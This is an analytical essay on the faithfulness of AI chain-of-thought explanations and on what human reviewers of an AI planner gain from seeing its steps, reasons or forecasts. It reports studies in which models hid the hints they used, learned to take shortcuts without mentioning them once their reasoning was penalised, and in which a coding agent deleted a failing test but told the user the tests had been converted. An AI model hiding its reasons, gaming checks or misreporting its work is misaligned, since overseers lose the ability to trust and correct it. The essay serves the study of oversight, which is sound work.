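A reviewer who can't check every effect of a plan might still hope to learn why the planner chose it. An explanation is faithful if it reports the reasons that produced the choice. If a planner's explanations are faithful, reading the rationale offered with a plan also reveals the planner's reasons, so a rule that requires only a clear rationale covers both. Otherwise, the reviewer has to examine the rationale and the planner's reasons separately.

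A language model can state its reasons in two places. Most recent models write out their working in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may also contain a justification for the reader. The hospital proposal is an answer, and the planner's working might be a much longer document that the reviewer never opens.

### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know a model's true reasons in advance, so they introduce one. They ask the model a question and record its answer, then ask again with an added hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

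The hospitals could try this on their planner by adding a note to the records that the finance director likes a certain supplier. If the planner then switches its recommendation to that supplier but cites only delivery times, it has left out a reason that changed its recommendation.

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not a sign of an honest one. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more, but their chains of thought mentioned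 them less than 2% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats much of the study's design.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful. The kind of hint made a big difference:

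| What the hint claimed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models least often disclosed their use of the two hints that resemble ordinary office pressure, one to defer to an expert and the other to stick to earlier advice. A planner could easily find both kinds of hint in a hospital's files.

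These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even on the same responses, a second scoring method that began with a keyword search gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a response can repeat the professor's opinion without acknowledging that the model relied on it.

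By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. This gap may be the most important result for a legibility rule, because a reviewer who receives only the proposal is reading the text that leaves out the most.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from real considerations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithfulness without them, partly by asking pairs of questions that can't both be correctly answered yes. Suppose a planner says yes when asked whether supplier A is more reliable than supplier B, and yes again when asked whether B is more reliable than A. If it supports each answer with different facts, those facts probably didn't decide either answer.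 In such tests, models trained to reason at length did better than others but still weren't fully faithful.

### Reasoning that the model needs to write down

A model may have its answer to a multiple-choice question before it writes anything. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains most of the failures in hint tests, since the model can then use its chain of thought merely to justify that answer. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to put its reasoning into the text, where a monitor can read it.

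An experiment by Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, supports part of this argument. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the error should carry through to it. With Google's Gemma 2, changing a number in the working for a school maths problem led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, because the model usually continued as though the error weren't there. The same kind of change in harder arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, so the model relied more on its written working when the task was harder. Jia and Mu point out that this shows how the text affects the answer, not that the text includes everything the model computed.

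A planner that compares prices, delivery schedules and reserves for six hospitals over five years would probably struggle without notes, so its notes should reveal more about its reasoning than those behind a quiz answer. But it may not need notes for every consideration. It could write pages about how long each reserve would last and then favour a supplier for a reason simple enough not to need writing down.

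*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested whether this happens. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had to decide which of ten thyroid conditions a patient had. The researchers took cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and asked many more times.

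Let p be the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact included and q the rate without it. The model could have reached at most a fraction q/p of its correct diagnoses without the fact's help, so the fact must have influenced at least

R = (p − q)/p

of them. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. Faithful explanations should cite it at least that often. This method also allows for chance, since a model may sometimes give the same answer for other reasons.

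The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, although the model couldn't have made the diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. When Bürger and colleagues inserted these facts only after the model had settled on an answer, the facts had about 7% and 14% of their full effect. Most of their influence therefore seems to have come from shaping the written reasoning.

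Bürger and colleagues expect a consideration to show up in the text if the model has to think about it for many steps in a row. If they're right, a planner that had to scheme at length to steer the hospitals' contract would probably leave traces, while one with a slight bias towards a familiar supplier might leave none. They haven't tested this, though, and they studied harmless tasks with fairly small models.

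A complete chain of thought can also be hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a model that twice suspects a mistake while solving a geometry problem. The two remarks look almost equally important. Du and colleagues measured their effects by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its working. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models could partly identify the important steps from the text, but fell well short of what was possible. A reviewer with forty pages of the hospital planner's working could read every sentence and still not know which one led it to choose a single supplier.

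Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times may not carry over directly from maths to purchasing, but an analyst could probably compare two suppliers in 40 minutes, so a model might be able to do so without writing out its reasoning.

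OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that chains of thought will become less revealing as models improve. Models that are better at predicting text do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains, as can training on other models' text. Eight months earlier, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI had found that models had little such control and called this reassuring.

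### When a penalty fell on the reasoning

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model for writing in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

The model kept taking shortcuts but discussed them openly 61% less, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also records a 26% rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at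 the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that didn't produce any model Google sells, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

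A penalty that isn't aimed at cheating can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its chain of thought described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

A legibility rule could create the same pressure. Suppose the hospitals reject every plan whose working mentions the supplier's gifts to staff, and the developer later trains the planner on those decisions. The planner could learn to ignore the gifts, or it could learn to leave them out of its working while still acting on them. Either would earn approval. Keeping reviewers' decisions out of the planner's training would again avoid this pressure, but the developer would lose an obvious way to correct a planner that acts on bad reasons.

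Developers might instead train models to be more open about their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that they should make openness a separate aim, because otherwise a chain of thought contains only what earned the model a good score. It warns in particular against rewarding short reasoning, since a model can drop the information a monitor needs and still get the answer right. A planner that learned to be brief for busy reviewers could leave out information they need in the same way.

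### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the mechanism that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total. Another worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the one and then add the tens.

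The answer was right, and the school method is a valid justification for it, but the tracing showed that the model used a different process. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to do addition separately, through practice, so it need not have been hiding anything. Similarly, a planner could give a textbook account of how to choose a supplier, and hold no belief that contradicts it, while choosing by a different method. An unfaithful explanation is therefore not proof that a planner is deceptive.

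This kind of tracing doesn't yet work on whole plans. Jia and Mu write that it can distinguish genuine computation from rationalisation, but that it is labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Adding two numbers is a much smaller task than choosing a supplier for six hospitals, which may involve thousands of intermediate results spread over many pages of text.

A method that takes less computation is to train a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a planted hint. These probes did as well as a language model monitor that read the entire chain of thought, and probes run after the reasoning was complete did better. So the model's internal activity contained information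 about its reasons that the monitor didn't get from the text.

The hospitals might use such a probe to detect when a planner is relying on the finance director's preference, but someone would first have to think of that reason and collect examples to train the probe on. A probe scores only one reason, and the reviewer would like a complete list. The pattern it detects may also be a by-product rather than a cause. Jia and Mu could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would follow an altered step, but when they pushed the activity in the corresponding direction, the model's behaviour mostly stayed the same.

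Changing the facts and running the planner again may be more practical for a whole plan. If the planner chooses the single supplier in 80 of 100 runs with the finance director's note and in 60 of 100 without it, the formula R = (p − q)/p, where p and q are those two rates, implies that the note influenced at least a quarter of the 80 choices. But each comparison tests only one suspected reason, and a planner that recognised the test might behave differently.

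### The case for reading explanations anyway

A reviewer may not need a complete account of the planner's reasons, only a sign that something is wrong. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that reading chains of thought misses some misbehaviour, but note that every other known oversight method does too. They recommend monitoring chains of thought alongside other methods, and warn developers that training decisions could easily destroy the value of doing so. Other researchers had already found that monitors reading chains of thought could reliably catch advanced models cheating on coding tasks.

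Zhang (2026) reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* that around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents included severe cases of overstating success, and about as many included severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, a user had asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent noted in its chain of thought that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary it told the user that the tests had been converted and didn't mention the removal.

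Models may also be more open about the reasons that should worry people most. In Young's study, they acknowledged the hint about unauthorised access more than twice as often as the hint about an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This bias would be useful in a planner, but only if it recognises which of its reasons are harmful.

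Hint tests may also exaggerate the problem, because they treat silence about a hint as unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Part of its evidence is that when a model is asked the same question many times, at least one chain of thought is more likely to mention the hint. This proves little by itself, since anything a model does occasionally is more likely to turn up in a larger sample. Stronger evidence is that chains of thought that never mention the hint still carry some of its influence to the answer. But this does little to help a reviewer, who has to find the reason in the text. In the thyroid experiment, for example, a patient's sex shaped the reasoning, but nobody could have learned this by reading it.

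How much a clean chain of thought should reassure the hospitals depends on how often a planner with a bad reason would mention it. Suppose the reviewer again starts with a 2% suspicion that the planner is hiding serious trouble at the supplier. If a planner that was hiding it would let it slip in 25% of its chains of thought, then finding nothing should lower the reviewer's suspicion only to

(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98) ≈ 1.5%

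If such a planner revealed it 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the reviewer's suspicion to about 0.2%. At either rate, a clear admission would be enough to stop the contract. Reading the planner's reasoning is therefore worth the reviewer's time even when explanations are often unfaithful, but a reviewer who finds nothing shouldn't conclude that nothing is wrong.

Explanations become more useful when the planner makes many decisions. If the same hidden reason affects ten weekly orders, and each order's chain of thought has an independent 25% chance of including it, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But reading more explanations would not reveal a reason that the planner never writes down, so the hospitals would still need to vary the inputs and see what changes.

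## What reviewers gain from seeing steps, reasons or predictions

Even an honest explanation protects the hospitals only if it improves the reviewer's decision. Each view of what a reviewer must understand implies showing the reviewer something different, whether the steps, the reasons, a forecast or the rejected alternatives. Researchers have tested some of these options by giving people good and bad proposals, varying what else they see, and counting their mistakes.

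A reviewer can err by accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. Let h be the share of good plans that reviewers accept and f, as before, the share of bad ones. Information helps reviewers tell good plans from bad if it widens the gap h − f. If it raises h and f equally, it only makes reviewers more likely to accept any plan, but the share of correct decisions can still rise. Suppose nine in ten plans are good, and a new display raises h from 80% to 90% and f from 40% to 50%. The share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 86%, even though the gap is unchanged and reviewers accept more bad plans than before.

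### Choosing between two plans

In one of the US Army's IMPACT experiments, 53 students directed uncrewed vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one of them. The recommendation was right in five of every eight missions. The students always saw the agent's reasoning. They made more correct choices when the display also showed the plans' predicted outcomes, and the most when it showed the agent's uncertainty as well.

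These results partly support the view that reviewers should foresee consequences. No student saw forecasts without the reasoning, so the forecasts may have helped only because students could also see the reasoning behind them. The experiment also didn't include a display of steps alone for comparison. A smaller follow-up found no difference in performance, which might mean that the benefit is small or that the follow-up had too few people to detect it.

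In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment with three levels of transparency. The lowest level mainly covered the proposed actions. At higher levels, people performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer to decide or having a higher workload. This is some evidence that a busy reviewer can absorb more than a list of steps.

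The agent in that experiment was wrong three times out of eight because it didn't account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports, which participants had to consider themselves. The mistaken planner makes the same kind of error, so a pharmacist who remembers a long shutdown could correct it. We can learn much less from the experiment about a planner that knows about the danger and leaves it out on purpose.

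Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also conclude that transparency improves performance, but they warn that showing uncertainty may make people trust an agent less and find it less usable. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad when the agent is wrong three times in eight. But a company that sells planners may drop the uncertainty display if customers dislike it, even if it helps them choose.

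### A reason and the age of a report

The Army's experiments with another agent, RoboLeader, show that seeing more of an agent's reasoning can also make people's decisions worse. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from command. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group got only the recommendation, a second also got the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third got the reason and the age of the report behind it.

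| What the message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct decisions, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | 3.25 | 14.1 |
| The recommendation and the reason | 1.14 | 15.7 |
| The recommendation, the reason and the report's age | 2.65 | 14.7 |

People who saw a few words of reasoning accepted 19% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% in the first group. They rejected 9% of the good ones, compared with 7%, so h − f rose from about 39 percentage points to 72. Adding the report's age undid most of this benefit. The participants could have found the right route without RoboLeader, using information from other sources. Wright and colleagues think the report's age made the situation seem ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent.

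The age of a report matters, since fog may lift within an hour, but the participants may not have known how much weight to give it. The hospital reviewer could have the same difficulty with a note that the delivery records cover only ten years. The note is true and important, but a reviewer who can't work out what ten clean years imply about the risk of a shutdown might assume that the planner has allowed for it.

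The group that caught the most errors trusted RoboLeader least, while the group that saw the report's age trusted it most. A hospital that asked its reviewers which display they trusted could choose the wrong one. But each group had only about 20 people, and the differences in total correct decisions weren't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the groups differed in how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

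*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a second experiment in which people also received information about the alternative route RoboLeader suggested. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on their complacency, and individual differences mattered more. Reviewers who can examine both options for themselves seem to need the agent's reasons less. For the hospitals, giving the pharmacist independent facts about using one supplier and using two may help more than a longer explanation from the planner.

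### The order of the targets

A plan's steps can distract people who have to act quickly. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey had 180 people play a game in which they defended cities from missiles. Each person tried one of six visual aids. One aid drew lines between the targets in the order the agent planned to aim at them. When people aimed for themselves with this aid, the share of threatening missiles they hit was nine percentage points lower than when they had no help.

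Another aid, which drew each missile's path, raised that share by three points and also made people's shots more accurate. Daronnat and colleagues class the missile paths as information about why the agent acts, and the order of targets as information about what comes next. For a reviewer, however, the order of targets is a list of steps, and a missile's path is a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. Classed this way, the results show that people benefited from seeing the forecast but were hindered by seeing the steps.

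This is weak evidence about reviewing a written plan. Each round lasted two minutes, while the hospital reviewer has an afternoon. Nobody had to approve anything, and extra lines on a crowded screen may have got in the way regardless of what they meant. But it does suggest that someone who must supervise a planner in real time, for instance while it reroutes deliveries during a shortage, shouldn't have to follow its whole plan on the same screen.

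### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people reviewed plans for six everyday jobs, written by an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All the participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

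For the 63 who could only look on, the results were:

| Job | Researchers' verdict on the plan | People who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

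On average, people trusted 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so h − f was about one percentage point. Seeing every step hardly helped them distinguish good plans from flawed ones. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, though, because the agent usually paid off the credit card despite the flaw in its plan. Trusting the currency plan was more clearly a mistake. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it always left one out. Even among people who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% ended up with both transactions done.

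The trip to Japan went wrong in the opposite way. The plan was good, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewers couldn't have found this by reading the plan. When people could check each action as it happened, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with a failed trip. The improvement supports reviewing steps, as long as the review continues after approval.

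Editing also made all three good plans worse on average, though it slightly improved the currency plan, and people found the extra work mentally demanding. A hospital reviewer who feels obliged to change something could likewise damage a good plan. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and newer models make fewer blunders of this sort, but their remaining flaws probably aren't easier to see.

### Questions that make the reviewer think

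A system can ask people something before they decide, instead of showing them more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks, together with the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed to include it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

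People who thought about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who thought about what might change accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed clearly from the people who had no question to answer. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, so their opinion was again a poor guide to what worked.

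A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to reverse the result. It ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group last for accuracy, and tasks with planted errors change from the hardest to the easiest. This would happen if the second analysis had counted mistakes instead of correct answers. Until someone settles whether it did, the experiment is only modest support for asking about assumptions.

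The idea suits the hospital plan. The obvious answer to "What does this plan assume about the supplier?" is that the supplier will keep delivering. A pharmacist who says this aloud is closer to thinking of a shutdown. But in the experiment, a language model wrote most of the answers people could choose from, although they could also write their own. If the hospital planner wrote the answers, it could offer "the supplier's prices will stay stable" and leave out the more important assumption that deliveries will continue.

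The layout of the steps can also help people think. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked an AI agent's finished work using either the chat or a diagram of the workflow. Those with the diagram remembered more of the major steps. In one task, the agent had read a list of existing product reviews but never used it to remove old reviews from an update. This was hard to notice in the final result, but the diagram showed that the two steps weren't connected.

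A diagram of this kind shows something like the causal links of classical planning, so it makes it easy to spot a step that nothing depends on. In another task, the agent falsely believed that a fictional place was in Europe, and no missing connection would reveal that error. The hospital plan's flaw is more like this false belief than an unused step, because the plan's steps fit together perfectly.

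### Reasoning that crowds out what people know

People often defer more to an AI system once they have seen its reasoning, even when they have information the system lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates should be hired. In the first 20 rounds, both the person and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the person also saw a personality rating, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants plainly that the AI didn't have this rating. Each person decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

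People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of their final decisions in the second half. Agreement rose to 81.3% with a short piece of reasoning and 81.7% with a long one. The extra information about personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the AI's reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long version.

Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning makes people rely less on what they know. The smaller gains don't prove this by themselves, because seeing the reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left them less room to improve. The rise in agreement is better evidence, because people agreed more when they had good grounds to disagree more. The effect is fairly small, and people with the personality rating still did much better than people without it.

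The pharmacist's memory of a factory fire is this sort of knowledge. The planner's argument for a single supplier could make her less inclined to use it, even if everything in the argument is true and she has been told that the records contain no shutdowns. Writing down her own view first might not prevent this, since the participants in the hiring experiment had already committed to an answer.

In the RoboLeader experiment, by contrast, a brief reason made people better at resisting wrong advice. One explanation is that RoboLeader's reason was a single fact about the route, which people could check against their own map. The hiring AI gave an argument for its recommendation, which readers could check only against their own judgement. If that explanation is right, the hospital planner should say "I found no shutdowns in ten years of records" instead of arguing that the supplier is reliable.

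Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people trust it more without making them more accurate. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions, with an AI assistant that was right on five of them. People who saw only the assistant's answers solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11 but trusted the assistant more. Those who saw its full reasoning solved 5.46.

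The last figure doesn't establish that the length of the reasoning hurt people, because the full reasoning came from a different model and people had to press a button to see its answer. The comparison between answers and summaries is easier to interpret, because both came from the same model. A summary is also closer to the rationale that accompanies a plan.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. People who had seen the full reasoning overestimated their score the most, by 2.44 problems. If a legibility rule relied on reviewers saying whether they understood, many who had been misled would therefore confidently say yes.

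### Why this and not that?

The view that a reviewer must know why the alternatives are worse has had less direct testing. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared contrastive explanations with fuller ones that don't focus on a particular alternative. BDI agents are programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose someone asks why an office robot took its own staff card to get coffee. The full answer lists six things, including that Ann is out of her office and that kitchen coffee is preferable to coffee from a shop. If they ask why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer includes only two of the six, that the robot has its own card and that it prefers to use it.

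Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. People who got the comparisons trusted both machines more than people who got full explanations. For the pancake robot, the median trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 with the comparisons and 3.0 with full explanations. But neither group trusted the machines more than people who got no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got none.

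The kind of explanation people preferred depended on the situation. One comparison explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. Winikoff suggests that people disliked this explanation because they hadn't expected the robot to throw the pancake, and because the comparison left out the more useful fact that the pancake was ready to flip.

These results concern trust in machines that were trustworthy, so they don't show whether a comparison would help someone reject a bad plan. The IMPACT experiments are a little more informative, because the students in them always chose between two plans and chose better when they knew more about both. But the students could rely on the better plan being one of the two, whereas the hospital reviewer sees only one plan.

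### What patients in medical trials understand

Evidence from medicine suggests that people can know the steps well and still be wrong about the reasons. In many clinical trials, researchers assign treatments at random so that they can compare them fairly. Patients often know which appointments, blood tests and pills to expect, but believe that a doctor chose their treatment because it was best for them. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named this the therapeutic misconception.

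A patient who believes the treatment was chosen for them could still describe every step of the trial correctly. Their mistake is about how the treatment was selected, which corresponds to the planner's reasons. It can lead to a second mistake, about consequences, because the patient is likely to expect more benefit from a treatment they think was chosen for them. Yet they may fully understand the official case for the trial, which is that doctors need to know which treatment works better.

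Researchers aren't supposed to hide that a trial assigns treatments by chance, and consent forms normally mention it. So patients can be told the true reason they got a treatment and still not take it in. They arrive assuming that doctors choose treatments for the good of the patient, which is correct almost everywhere else in medicine, and a paragraph about random assignment may not be enough to change that assumption.

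A hospital reviewer may assume that an automated planner cares whether patients go weeks without a drug, because every person who has proposed a purchasing plan to her has cared. The proposal could accurately state that "plans were scored on cost and number of stockouts", and she might still not notice that the score ignores how long each stockout lasts. It would be better to quiz her on how the planner would have scored a plan with the same number of stockouts, at the same cost, if each one lasted a month. The right answer is that the score would not have changed.

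The comparison shows that adding the planner's reasons to a proposal doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will know them. It is imperfect because patients in trials are often ill and hopeful, which may make the misconception more attractive to them, whereas a reviewer is at work and has less reason to want the plan to be good.

### How far this applies to a more capable planner

As in the hospital case, people in the experiments had limited time and had to accept or reject someone else's proposal, which was sometimes wrong in ways that looked reasonable. In the IMPACT and hiring experiments, people also had information that the machine lacked, as a local pharmacist would.

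However, the experimenters had to know which answers were right, so they mostly chose problems that a person could solve. A participant with RoboLeader, for example, could have planned the route alone. When a planner is much better than its reviewer, the reviewer's own answer might usually be worse, and disagreeing more often could make the results worse too. The benefit of seeing reasons would then depend on whether the reviewer can recognize the few cases in which she knows better.

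RoboLeader was also wrong one time in three, far more often than a good planner would be. Suppose a hospital planner is wrong one time in a hundred, and its reviewers do as well as the best group in that experiment, catching 81% of bad plans and rejecting 9% of good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would catch eight of the ten bad ones and reject about 87 of the 990 good ones, or about eleven good plans for every bad one caught. The hospitals would probably tell them to be less strict, and they would then miss more of the bad plans. Reviewers who almost never see an error may also stop looking for errors.

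None of the displays came from a planner trying to get a bad plan approved. Researchers wrote the short messages that gave RoboLeader's reasons, and the errors in the writing plans were planted at the researchers' request. A deceptive planner would choose which facts to show, and it might give a long argument, as in the hiring experiment, rather than a single checkable fact, as with the convoy. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study faced something closer to this problem. They accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained on approval, though later work has cast doubt on how common the problem is.

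Most participants were students or people recruited online, with little at stake. Experts might resist a machine's argument because they trust their own knowledge, or they might give in to it more readily if it used the language of their field. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the hiring experiment can't show which happens.

The most useful experiment for the hospitals would test separately the kinds of information that earlier experiments mostly added one after another. Pharmacists could review purchasing plans from a strong planner, a few of which would have a serious omission. One group would see only the steps, and the other groups would also see either the rationale, a forecast or a rejected alternative. Some plans should come from a planner rewarded for getting approval. If each pharmacist judged one flawed plan, the experiment would need about 90 pharmacists per group to have a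 good chance of detecting a fall in f from 50% to 30%. The RoboLeader experiment had about 20 people per group.
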